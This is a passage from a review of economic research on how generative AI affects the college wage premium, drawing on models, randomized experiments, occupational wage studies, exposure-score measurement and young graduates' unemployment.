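Whether AI fits this model depends on how hard it is to learn. Hassan and colleagues cite earlier work by Francesco Caselli, in which technologies widen inequality when they are hard to learn and narrow it when they are easy to learn. Less educated workers have been slower to adopt AI, which suggests that using a chatbot productively at work is harder than it looks, even though it takes instructions in plain English.

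### From assistant to autonomous worker

The models so far mostly hold AI's role fixed. Ide and Talamàs (2023) show in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that who benefits can change when AI moves from giving advice to doing the work itself. People in their model differ in how hard a problem they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, who take on problems as they arrive, and the more knowledgeable become solvers, who help when workers get stuck.

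An AI assistant that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because it gives them cheap expert help without competing for their work. It has both benefits and drawbacks for the most knowledgeable workers, since it may compete with them as a source of advice.

An autonomous agent can also take on problems itself. If it knows about as much as a typical worker, it competes with workers directly. The best solvers switch to supervising AI, and the remaining human workers get help from less able solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain, and the least knowledgeable lose unless the agent is fairly capable.

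If the AI agent knows as much as a solver, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can consult it cheaply, and the most knowledgeable gain because they have capable agents to supervise. The people who lose are in the middle, and a person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses.

Ide and Talamàs's wage formula shows why. A person who supervises AI agents earns

number of agents × (own success rate − AI's success rate)

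Suppose that an AI solves 85% of problems, that one person can supervise 10 agents, and that each solved problem is worth 1. A supervisor who can solve 97% of problems earns 10 × 0.12, or 1.2, and one who can solve them all earns 1.5. If the AI improves to 94%, its agents need help less often, so one person can supervise 25 of them. The person who can solve everything still earns 1.5, but the person who can solve 97% would earn only 0.75 from supervising and does better working alone for 0.97. If the AI could solve every problem, supervisors would have nothing to add, and even the most knowledgeable people would earn less.

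The model ranks people by knowledge, not by degrees, so its prediction for the premium depends on how much graduates know relative to AI. The effect could change direction more than once. An AI assistant would lower the premium, while an autonomous agent less capable than most graduates would raise it. Once agents matched the typical graduate, the premium for people with only a bachelor's degree could fall again, even as the best specialists' earnings pulled further ahead.

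Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to explain why experiments often find the largest gains among less skilled workers. They note that those experiments tested assistants. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly argues that it is far from clear whether this levelling effect would survive a move to agents that manage whole processes. Autor and Thompson cite chess and Go as a warning, since teams of humans and computers beat either alone for only a short time before human help stopped improving the computers' play.

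Autor and Thompson argue that if AI could eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, human labour would lose its scarcity value, and the premium would then compare two groups whose labour was worth almost nothing. They are confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

### Predictions and assumptions compared

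Several of these models predict inequality or the value of knowledge instead of the college premium, so some entries in the premium column are inferences from those results.

| Model | College premium | Value of experience | Graduate employment | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Falls within exposed occupations | Rises early in a career, can fall later | No prediction | AI gives everyone in an occupation the same codified knowledge |
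| Althoff and Reichardt | Probably falls | Workers learn less on the job | No unemployment in the model | AI lowers the skill that tasks require |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Probably rises, though lower entry barriers limit the rise | No prediction | More people enter expert jobs, with or without degrees | Buyers switch readily between occupations' products |
| Carpena and Galle | Falls by about 0.4 log points, including hours and employment | Hardly changes: gains are similar at all ages | Rises by about 2.5%, slightly less than for high-school graduates | AI affects everyone in an occupation equally |
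| Autor and Thompson, simpler tasks automated | Rises | Rises, as for senior engineers | Falls in the affected occupations | AI leaves graduates the expert part of their jobs |
| Autor and Thompson, expert tasks automated | Falls | Falls where AI replaces what experience taught | Rises in the affected occupations, with less expert entrants | AI takes over the expert part of graduates' jobs |
| Hassan and colleagues, if AI speeds up invention | Rises, then falls back | Premium may rise first among the young | Fixed in the model | Graduates learn new technologies faster |
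| Ide and Talamàs, AI as assistant | Falls | No separate prediction | Everyone works | AI can advise but not work alone |
| Ide and Talamàs, autonomous AI | Rises while AI knows less than most graduates, can fall once it catches up | No separate prediction | Everyone works, but roles change | Graduates know more than the AI they supervise |

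## Experiments on whether AI narrows gaps between workers

Most of the models that predict a lower premium assume that AI helps less educated workers more. Researchers can test this by randomly giving some people AI, setting everyone the same task and comparing the results. Weaker performers gained more in most of these experiments, but few experiments compared gains by education, which is what matters for the college premium.

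### Differences by education

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The more educated group had completed more than half of a further degree, and 71% of them had finished it.

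Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The email came with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, for which they could earn up to about $18. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Everyone then answered questions about the same case without AI.

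The table gives scores in standard deviations, measured from the average of less educated participants who had no AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause of the problem, no AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem, with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
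| Minutes taken, no AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken, with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Follow-up score, no AI earlier | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up score, AI earlier | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap in task scores between the more and less educated groups, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. It did not narrow the gap in speed. The scoring scale may also have hidden part of the more educated group's lead, because 21% of that group scored at or near the maximum of 10 when using AI, compared with 13% of the less educated group.

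In the chat logs, both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. More educated participants gave more specific instructions, while less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their answer unchanged.

An earlier British experiment found no such narrowing. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, asked 1,041 adults to improve a badly written email, judge two essays on universal basic income and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. AI raised average scores by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations, depending on the task, but people with and without university degrees gained about equally. People aged 35 or under gained more than those over 50.

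Differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. In the Argentine study, Cruces and colleagues designed the task to be hard for less educated people, so there was a large gap to close. In the British study, graduates had a statistically clear lead only on the difficult text. Everyone in the British study already had a ChatGPT account, compared with only about 16% of the people the polling company first asked, so the non-graduates were probably unusual. Participants also had to give ChatGPT the material themselves, and the 2023 version they used was much weaker than GPT-4.1. The Argentine result therefore shows that AI can close most of an education gap on a suitable task, but not that it usually does.

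Skill in using AI may matter separately from education. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at a Texas university, mostly engineers, spent three days learning how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with other resources. Access to ChatGPT raised the average result. Students who were skilled at prompting the model and checking its answers gained the most, while those who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most. The study is weaker evidence about work because the students rated their own skill with AI and were studying AI itself.

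### Novices and experts

The belief that AI narrows gaps between workers comes mostly from studies published between 2023 and 2025, which compared people within one occupation. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, summarizes the best known. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 professionals. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained the most. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI raised the quality of work by about 43% for those who had started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half. When a software firm gave an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in stages, less experienced agents resolved 30 to 35% more issues an hour, while the best agents gained little.

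All of Noy and Zhang's participants had been to college, so their experiment could not measure a gap between graduates and non-graduates. If AI helps a new graduate catch up with an experienced one, it narrows inequality among graduates and may leave the college premium unchanged.

### Skills after the tool is gone

In the Argentina experiment, having used AI did not make people worse at the follow-up questions. The less educated group kept a gain of 0.171 standard deviations, about a seventh of what AI had added to their task scores. The gap between the more and less educated groups was smaller among people who had used AI than among those who had never had it, but that difference could easily be chance.

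Among participants who had asked for a lot of help, the gain depended on how long they worked. Those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.732 in the follow-up, and those who spent less time scored 0.065, though both groups had handed in equally good answers. Participants chose how long to spend, so motivation may explain some of the difference. The follow-up questions came straight after the task and covered the same case, so they measured what people had taken in that day, not whether they had acquired a skill.

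Imas also describes a less encouraging experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without it, and finished only about two minutes sooner. Engineers who asked the AI to explain concepts did well, while those who handed over the whole task did badly. If beginners at work also hand over whole tasks, AI could close the gap between them and experienced workers now, but the gap could reopen later because the beginners gained less experience.

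### When stronger performers gain more

A field experiment in Kenya found that AI widened the gap. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in 2023 and gave half of them access to a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. The others received a written business guide. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

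Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which raised costs or reduced margins. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. A car-wash owner, for instance, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

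The experiment ranked owners by past performance, not education, and running a business differs from most employment. But the experiment measured money earned over several months, which is closer to pay than a grade on a 20-minute exercise is.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies. AI narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in three, those on investment analysis, debating and the Kenyan businesses. In the paper's model, the same technology can both narrow and widen the gap as it improves. The model assumes that a job consists of two tasks, and that workers hand one of them to AI only if it does that task better than they do.

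Suppose a stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks and a weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both. Each worker's output is the square root of the product of their two skills. AI can do only the first task.

| AI's skill at the first task | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
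| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first, AI helps only the weaker worker. Once AI is better than both workers, who produces more depends on the second task, and the gap in their output grows until it is larger than it was without AI.

Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference, but the college premium depends on the ratio. In this example, the ratio falls and stays down. It climbs back towards 2.25 only if the two tasks are harder to substitute for each other than in the square-root formula. Benzell and Myers also assume that people never use AI where it would make them perform worse, so their model can't explain the losses in Kenya.

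### From output to pay

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of how AI affected performance on a particular task, but they do not show what employers would pay for the improvement. A gap of 0.548 standard deviations has no fixed dollar value because it only measures a difference in scores relative to their usual spread. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, takes early results as a hint that the college premium will fall, while Cruces and colleagues decline to treat their estimates as predictions about wages.

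Workers who produce more with AI don't necessarily earn more. Danish workers report that chatbots make them more productive, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out earnings effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

Even if pay did follow output, one task is only part of a job. Suppose a graduate earns $1,500 a week and a non-graduate earns $1,000 in the same job, which has five tasks of equal value. Each task accounts for $300 of the graduate's pay and $200 of the non-graduate's. If AI halves the gap on one task by raising the non-graduate's output to $250, the non-graduate earns $1,050 and the premium falls from 50% to 43%. If AI halved the gap on all five tasks, the premium would fall to 20%.

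The smaller fall is still 4.9 log points, nearly as much as Azar and colleagues report for the whole country since 2022. But AI would lower the national premium by that much only if it helped the average non-graduate this much relative to the average graduate, and the two mostly do different jobs. The gain could also be worth less than $50. Imas points out that tasks AI does not speed up can become bottlenecks. For example, faster drafting is worth little if every draft then waits a week for approval.

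AI helps more with some tasks than with others. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a British pilot with 500 people in which AI raised the quality of monitoring and technical design work by 22 to 23%. AI also cut the time needed to interpret information by 42% without improving quality, and it made no measurable difference to planning.

Employers may also respond by changing whom they hire. Experiments measure what workers do with a tool they are given, so they miss a firm's decision to have AI do the task without a worker, as Lichtinger observes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. If AI took over the fifth task in the example, and both workers spread their time over the other four at the same hourly value, their work would again be worth $1,500 and $1,000, and the premium would return to 50%.

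AI can reduce demand even for the workers whose productivity it raises most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, find that junior employment has fallen at firms that adopt AI, and they explain how higher productivity could reduce demand for junior staff. Suppose a firm needs 120 reports a month and each junior can write 10, so it employs 12 juniors. If AI raises each junior's output to 15, the firm needs only 8, unless cheaper reports bring in more business or juniors take over some of the seniors' work.

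The effect on the premium depends on whether the juniors have degrees. If they don't, and competition for other jobs pushes non-graduates' average pay down to $950, the premium rises to 58% even though AI narrowed the gap in output. In law or consulting, most juniors are graduates, so the same loss of demand would tend to lower graduates' pay.

The price of what workers produce can also change. Suppose AI makes graduates 20% more productive in work that non-graduates do not do, and does not affect other work. If prices stay the same, the graduate's work is worth $1,800 and the premium rises to 80%. If competition lowers the price of that work by a quarter, it is worth $1,350 and the premium falls to 35%. An experiment with a few hundred people cannot show which will happen, because its participants produce too little to affect market prices.

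Whether AI narrows the gap also depends on who uses it. In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues offered it equally to less and more educated participants, and access raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.834 for the more educated. But Imas cites evidence that use is concentrated among middle- and higher-paid white-collar workers. If 80% of the more educated had access and only 40% of the less educated did, the average gap in the Argentine results would grow from 0.548 to about 0.72 standard deviations. It would shrink only if the less educated were at least about two-thirds as likely to have access.

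Non-graduates moving into graduate jobs could have a larger effect on pay. If AI let one in ten non-graduates take a job at $1,400 a week while the rest stayed at $1,000, their average pay would rise to $1,040 and the premium would fall to 44%. It would fall further if the added competition lowered graduates' pay. Non-graduates could not make this move if employers or licensing rules still required a degree. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people with AI easily outscored more educated people without it, but employers can give AI to graduates too. Non-graduates would then have to accept lower pay or do the work nearly as well to be hired.

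## Wages in occupations more and less exposed to AI

Experiments measure what workers produce with AI, but not what employers pay them. To study pay, economists compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see whether wages grew more slowly in jobs whose tasks AI can do. Several estimates put the wage loss in highly exposed jobs at 3% to 11%, relative to less exposed ones. Other studies find no effect on pay, or a positive one.

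### Exposure's share of the fall in the premium

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, who report the steepest recent fall in the premium, also estimate how much of it AI could account for. They matched wages in the monthly CPS records to a score for how exposed each occupation's tasks are to generative AI. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Marginal Revolution, going from zero to full exposure lowered log wages by 0.086 by 2026, or about 8% of pay. Graduates hold more of the exposed jobs, so slower wage growth in those jobs lowers the premium. In the abstract, they estimate that this contributed roughly 28% of the fall since 2022.

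The calculation multiplies the wage effect by the difference in average exposure between college-educated and other workers. The premium fell by 0.051, and 28% of that is 0.0143. Dividing this by the wage effect, 0.086, gives an exposure difference of about 0.17. For example, if average exposure were 0.45 for graduates and 0.28 for other workers, graduates' wages would fall by 3.9 log points and other workers' by 2.4, which would lower the premium by about 1.5 log points.

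That leaves 72% of the fall, or about 3.7 log points, unexplained. The abstract calls the patterns "noncausal", though it also concludes that AI's displacement of white-collar tasks plays a meaningful role. The Marginal Revolution post is more sceptical and does not attribute the changes to AI.

The comparison cannot distinguish slow wage growth in exposed jobs from fast wage growth in unexposed ones. The least exposed occupations include construction labourers, truck drivers and waiters. If a worker shortage raised pay in those jobs, exposure would appear to lower wages even without any effect from AI. High-school graduates' real pay did rise after 2022, so this is a serious alternative explanation.

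AI's 28% share also depends on the size of the fall. The official medians show a drop of only 2.6 log points, so the same 1.4-point effect would account for 55% of it.

### Official, posted and starting wages

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, avoid part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same industry or firm. They study only industries that rely heavily on office work: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative support. They measure exposure with the Eloundou index, which runs from 0 to 1. They also allow pay in jobs suited to remote work to change differently over time from pay in other jobs.

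The wage data for all employees come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of occupations, which gives median hourly pay for 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. The wage data for new positions come from Revelio, a database that draws on online résumés and professional profiles and runs to June 2026. The last column of the table shows how far real pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure relative to one at the 10th.

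| Measure of pay | Average coefficient since 2023, zero to full exposure | Relative fall by the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Official median hourly pay | −0.078 | 4.9% (2025) |
| Wages in job advertisements | −0.105 | 8.71% (2026) |
| Starting wages in new positions | −0.140 | 10.76% (2026) |

These are relative losses, so pay in exposed occupations may still have risen. IESE Insight's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility*, an article from the business school where Azar and Giné work, reports that wages in highly exposed sectors "fell 4.9%", but the estimate doesn't show that wages fell in absolute terms or that they differed between sectors.

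The percentages also cover different ranges of exposure. Each is calculated as 100 × (e^(coefficient × exposure gap) − 1), where the exposure gap is the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles. With the latest coefficients, −0.083 in the official data and −0.266 for starting wages, the formula implies gaps of about 0.61 and 0.43, respectively. For the same difference in exposure, the effect on starting wages is more than three times as large as the effect on wages in the official data.

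A larger effect on new positions is plausible, because offers to new hires respond to the market faster than the pay of existing employees. But Revelio estimates most starting wages with a model that combines job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and the CPS. The advertised wages, which don't depend on that model, show a fall about three-quarters as large on average.

The official result is more sensitive to weighting. Azar and colleagues weight the data to make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable, which gives an average coefficient of −0.078. The coefficient is −0.116 with one alternative set of weights and −0.021 with none. If these coefficients held for the whole economy and the exposure gap between graduates and others were 0.17, AI would account for between 7% and 38% of the 5.1-point fall in the premium.

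The timing also differs. In the official data, the effect is too small in 2023 to distinguish from chance, peaks in 2024 and then shrinks. The effect on starting wages grows to its peak in 2026, which is closer to what one would expect as AI improved and more people used it.

The starting-wage result holds up well against the objection that other shocks hit exposed jobs after 2022. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and year, so a company-wide hiring freeze or a rise in borrowing costs cannot explain the result. In their strictest version, they compare groups of workers in the same detailed occupation whose specialties differed in exposure before ChatGPT. The coefficient is −0.262, larger in magnitude than the main estimate. Accounting for new workers' education barely changes the result, and accounting for their experience reduces it only slightly.

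By 2026, pay for new junior positions had fallen by about 7.5% at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th, and pay for mid-level positions by 3.2%. The estimated 1.8% fall for senior positions could be due to chance. Rank mattered more than age, as junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties. All three falls are smaller than the overall fall of 10.76%, which suggests that part of the overall fall came from a shift towards lower-ranked, lower-paid positions, although differences between the samples could also explain some of the gap.

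Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to change employers. The share who left in a year fell by 3.0 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, almost entirely because fewer moved straight to another job. Moves out of work did not clearly change, and the official data show no detectable effect on employment. Azar and colleagues infer that exposed workers have fewer good offers elsewhere, which lets employers hold down pay. In the most exposed fifth of the distribution, a 1% higher advertised wage reduced the chance that a worker would leave by about 5.2% before ChatGPT's release and by 2.9% afterward.

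If that is right, wages can fall even when workers produce as much as before. But the same pattern would appear if employers wanted fewer people for these tasks, and the estimates cannot separate the two explanations. Workers who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8 to 9% higher than comparable colleagues, so the losses vary within exposed jobs.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín have become more cautious about claiming causation. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), an earlier version of the work, they presented a 4.5% fall in average pay at exposed firms as "causal evidence". In the 2026 version, they say that a causal reading requires any remaining shocks after 2022 to be unrelated to exposure.

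### The return to schooling within exposed occupations

When pay falls across a whole occupation, the college premium shrinks only because graduates are more likely to work there. AI could also narrow the pay gap between more and less educated workers in the same job. Levy Yeyati and colleagues expect this because AI supplies some of the knowledge that schools teach. They test it with 655,919 observations from monthly CPS records from 2018 to June 2026, comparing the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter.

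They find that the wage gain from each year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points, from a base of 7.5, in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Over four years of college, that is a fall of about 2.2 log points. Before the release, someone with 16 years of schooling earned about 30 log points (35%) more than someone with 12 in the same exposed occupation. The fall reduces this to 27.8 log points, or 32%. Allowing for sampling error, the four-year fall could be between 0.7 and 3.7 log points.

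Levy Yeyati and colleagues also estimate that a worker with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than if pay there had kept pace with pay in less exposed occupations. The last four years of schooling account for 2.2 points of that gap, so the estimated loss for a worker in the same occupation with the same experience but 12 years of schooling is 1.0 log point.

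These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the national premium. If the exposed group contains a quarter of all workers, 71% of them graduates, and about 40% of all workers have degrees, then roughly 45% of graduates and 12% of non-graduates work in exposed occupations. The premium would fall by 0.45 × 3.2 − 0.12 × 1.0, or about 1.3 log points. This estimate includes the narrowing within occupations, but it is still close to the 1.4 log points that the premium paper attributes to exposure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies use the same wage records and cover similar dates. The estimate also ignores any effect on the middle half of occupations.

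The losses seem to have been largest at the start of careers. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for those with 25 years. Pay therefore grew faster with experience early in careers, but from a lower starting point. Extending the fitted curve back to the first year of work gives a new graduate in an exposed job a loss of about 6 log points, nearly twice the loss after 15 years. This is consistent with the large fall in pay for junior positions at the firms in Revelio's data.

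Besides the test with a false date, three checks support the schooling estimate:

- In the four years before the release, the difference in returns between the two groups hardly moved. This counts against the earlier start that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* proposes, at least for this measure of pay.
- Leaving out computing and mathematical occupations, which suffered in the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, gives −0.49.
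- Letting each occupation have its own return to schooling before 2022 gives −0.58.

The pattern over time fits AI less well, because an effect of AI should have become stronger as use spread. The largest fall, 0.91 log points, came in the first 12 months, when relatively few people used chatbots at work, and the effect did not grow steadily afterwards.

A comparison of the two least exposed quarters of occupations also raises a doubt. AI should have had little effect on either, yet the return to schooling in the more exposed of the two fell relative to the other by about as much as in the main comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the gap between these two quarters was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas the gap in their main comparison was not. This is a fair defence of the main result, but something other than AI was reducing the return to schooling in part of the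 labour market, and it could have reached the exposed occupations after 2022.

Absawy's working paper, *The effect of artificial intelligence technology on the returns to human capital* (2026), also combines CPS data with exposure scores but points to a rising education premium instead. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute the difference partly to masked high pay, which affects 11.5% of their observations in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the least exposed. They also estimate the effects of schooling and experience together and let the effect of experience vary over a career. Masking alone may not explain the difference, because their estimate shrank but did not turn positive even under the harshest treatment of masked pay.

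### Studies that find steady or rising pay

Simpler comparisons show little sign of falling pay. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a February 2026 analysis for the Dallas Fed, Davis reports that average weekly wages rose by 8.5% after autumn 2022 in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% nationwide. In computer systems design, wages rose by 16.7%, but employment fell by 5% over the period while total US employment grew by 2.5%.

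Average pay can rise when lower-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm has six senior employees on $2,500 a week and four juniors on $1,500, an average of $2,100. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises by 7% to $2,250. Davis notes that the fall in employment was concentrated among the young, so this could explain some of the rise in average pay.

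It cannot easily explain another of Davis's results. Across 205 occupations, there was no relation at all between exposure and wage growth after 2022. Davis then took account of each occupation's experience premium, the percentage gap between the pay of experienced workers and beginners. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with the following changes in annual wage growth:

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth |
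|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40%, the median | −0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 |

Davis interprets this as AI replacing both beginners and experienced staff in jobs that need little practical judgment, but only beginners in jobs that need a lot. Lawyers and credit analysts are in the second group, with experience premiums above 100%. Since many graduates work in such occupations, AI could be supporting graduates' average pay while hurting those who are just starting.

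The flat result in Davis's Dallas Fed study and the wage falls that Azar and colleagues report are closer than they look. Davis compares occupations across the whole economy, while Azar and colleagues compare them within office industries and reweight them. Without that reweighting, their official wage estimate is also close to zero.

Comparisons between industries can also give a different answer from comparisons within them. According to ProMarket, Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston find that production, employment and wages are rising in industries exposed to generative AI, with most of the added revenue going to profits. Azar and colleagues remove these industry-wide gains from their estimates. If AI raised average pay in finance by 5%, but analysts' pay by only 2% and receptionists' by 8%, a comparison within finance would show a relative loss for analysts. The industry-wide gain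 also affects the national premium, because graduates in finance would still have gained on workers in other industries whose pay did not change.

Payroll records conflict with the wage studies more directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the adjustment to AI has so far appeared mainly in employment and not in base pay, while Azar and colleagues find lower wages and no detectable loss of jobs. The findings may differ partly because existing employees' base pay rarely falls, so a weaker job market affects new offers first. But the official median wages also cover existing employees, and Azar and colleagues' main estimate still shows a relative fall in them.

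Studies that follow occupations also miss people who never enter them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial earnings fell by 13% for graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the college premium, but a comparison of programmers' pay with shop assistants' pay leaves out that graduate's lost earnings. If such moves increase competition for less exposed jobs and hold down wages there, the comparison also understates the effect of exposure.

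### How exposure scores can mislead

All these estimates rely on scores that approximate how much AI changes each job, which nobody measures directly. Some scores, such as the Felten and Eloundou indexes, are based on what AI could do. Others are based on records of which tasks people use chatbots for. Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* that scores based on these records reflect who uses a particular product as well as how exposed their work is.

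Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and 52% of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut write a score based on such records as

score = r × true exposure + error

where r is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. From the consumer figures, r is about 9.4 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation. If true exposure were 0.5 in computing and 0.1 in food preparation, a ratio of 5, the scores would differ by a factor of almost 600.

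Errors of this kind change the estimated effect of AI even when the true effect is constant. In Yin and Ogut's framework, a large sample would give

estimate = true effect × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises, on average, when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the error. If the true effect is −0.10 and κ is 4, the estimate is −0.080 when λ is 1 and −0.047 when λ is 2. Collecting more conversations from the same platform wouldn't correct this bias, because the users would still be unrepresentative.

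Yin and Ogut built ten versions of one exposure score, changing only the source of the conversations. They used each version to estimate the effect of exposure on employment after 2022, in census survey data with 13.1 million observations. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the first release of consumer Claude data and by 0.22 with the latest release. Using data from the business channel instead made the estimated effect positive.

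Yin and Ogut then adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of employment. The estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and became indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42%. The adjustment does not correct for differences within an occupation, such as accountants using a chatbot for only certain tasks.

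Exposure scores based on conversation records are also better at showing where AI assists workers than where it replaces them. If a firm replaced its translators with software, those translators would no longer appear as users, and their occupation would look less exposed.

This criticism concerns employment estimates, and the main wage studies use ratings of what AI could do instead of records of its use. But Azar and colleagues repeated their starting-wage analysis with data on Claude use, and the coefficient shrank from −0.140 to −0.041. They treat that result as descriptive because wages and the mix of workers may influence who uses AI.

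Exposure ratings stay fixed as AI improves, and they don't reflect whether a firm has adopted it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues could match only about two-thirds of their observations to a detailed occupation, and gave most of the rest the average score for a broader group of occupations. If the resulting errors are random, they make the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

The errors are not random if a score also picks up some other feature of office work. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the Felten index with the Eloundou index, the fall in the return to schooling was similar (0.42 log points instead of 0.55), but most of the early-career rise in the return to experience disappeared. When they divided the Felten index by type of AI, they found a larger fall in the return to schooling for exposure to image generation than for exposure to language models. This is hard to reconcile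 with their theory that AI competes with the knowledge taught in schools, because language models supply far more of that knowledge than image generators do. The two scores rank many of the same occupations highly, so some of the estimated effect may come from something else those occupations have in common.

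## Graduates' unemployment and job-finding in household surveys

Wage studies leave out people without jobs. The CPS also asks people whether they are looking for work, and the answers show that young college graduates have been losing part of their advantage since about 2000, around the time the wage premium stopped growing. It is harder to tell whether AI has added to that loss, because the survey reaches few new graduates each month.

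### Young college and high-school graduates since 1976

*Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025) compares people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a four-year degree with people of the same age who stopped at high school. For decades, the unemployment rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the high-school graduates. The gap widened after the 2008 financial crisis, when high-school graduates had particular trouble finding new jobs, and has since narrowed, apart from a brief jump during the pandemic. It averaged 2.5 points over the year to July 2025, close to the low of 2.4 in March 2024. The gap had not been this narrow since the late 1970s.

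Changes in both groups narrowed the unemployment gap between young high-school graduates and young college graduates. Unemployment among the high-school graduates is well below its historical average, while unemployment among the college graduates is at a level that earlier cohorts rarely experienced outside recessions.

An unemployment rate depends on how fast people enter unemployment and how fast they leave it. Take 1,000 young graduates, of whom 960 have jobs and 40 are unemployed. If 2% of those with jobs become unemployed each month and 48% of the unemployed stop being so, about 19 people move in each direction and the rate stays at 4%. Now suppose the exit rate falls to 38%. Only 15 people leave unemployment the next month while 19 still enter, so the total grows until it reaches 50. At that point 19 people are again moving each way, and the rate settles at 5%, although nobody has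 become more likely to lose a job. In general,

unemployment rate = entry rate / (entry rate + exit rate)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the monthly rates that Cline and Kaymak report.

| Group and period | Enter unemployment | Leave unemployment | Implied unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school, 1976–2000 | 3.9% | 41.2% | 8.6% |
| College, 1976–2000 | 1.8% | 47.0% | 3.7% |
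| High school, year to June 2025 | 3.9% | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| College, year to June 2025 | 1.9% | 37.1% | 4.9% |

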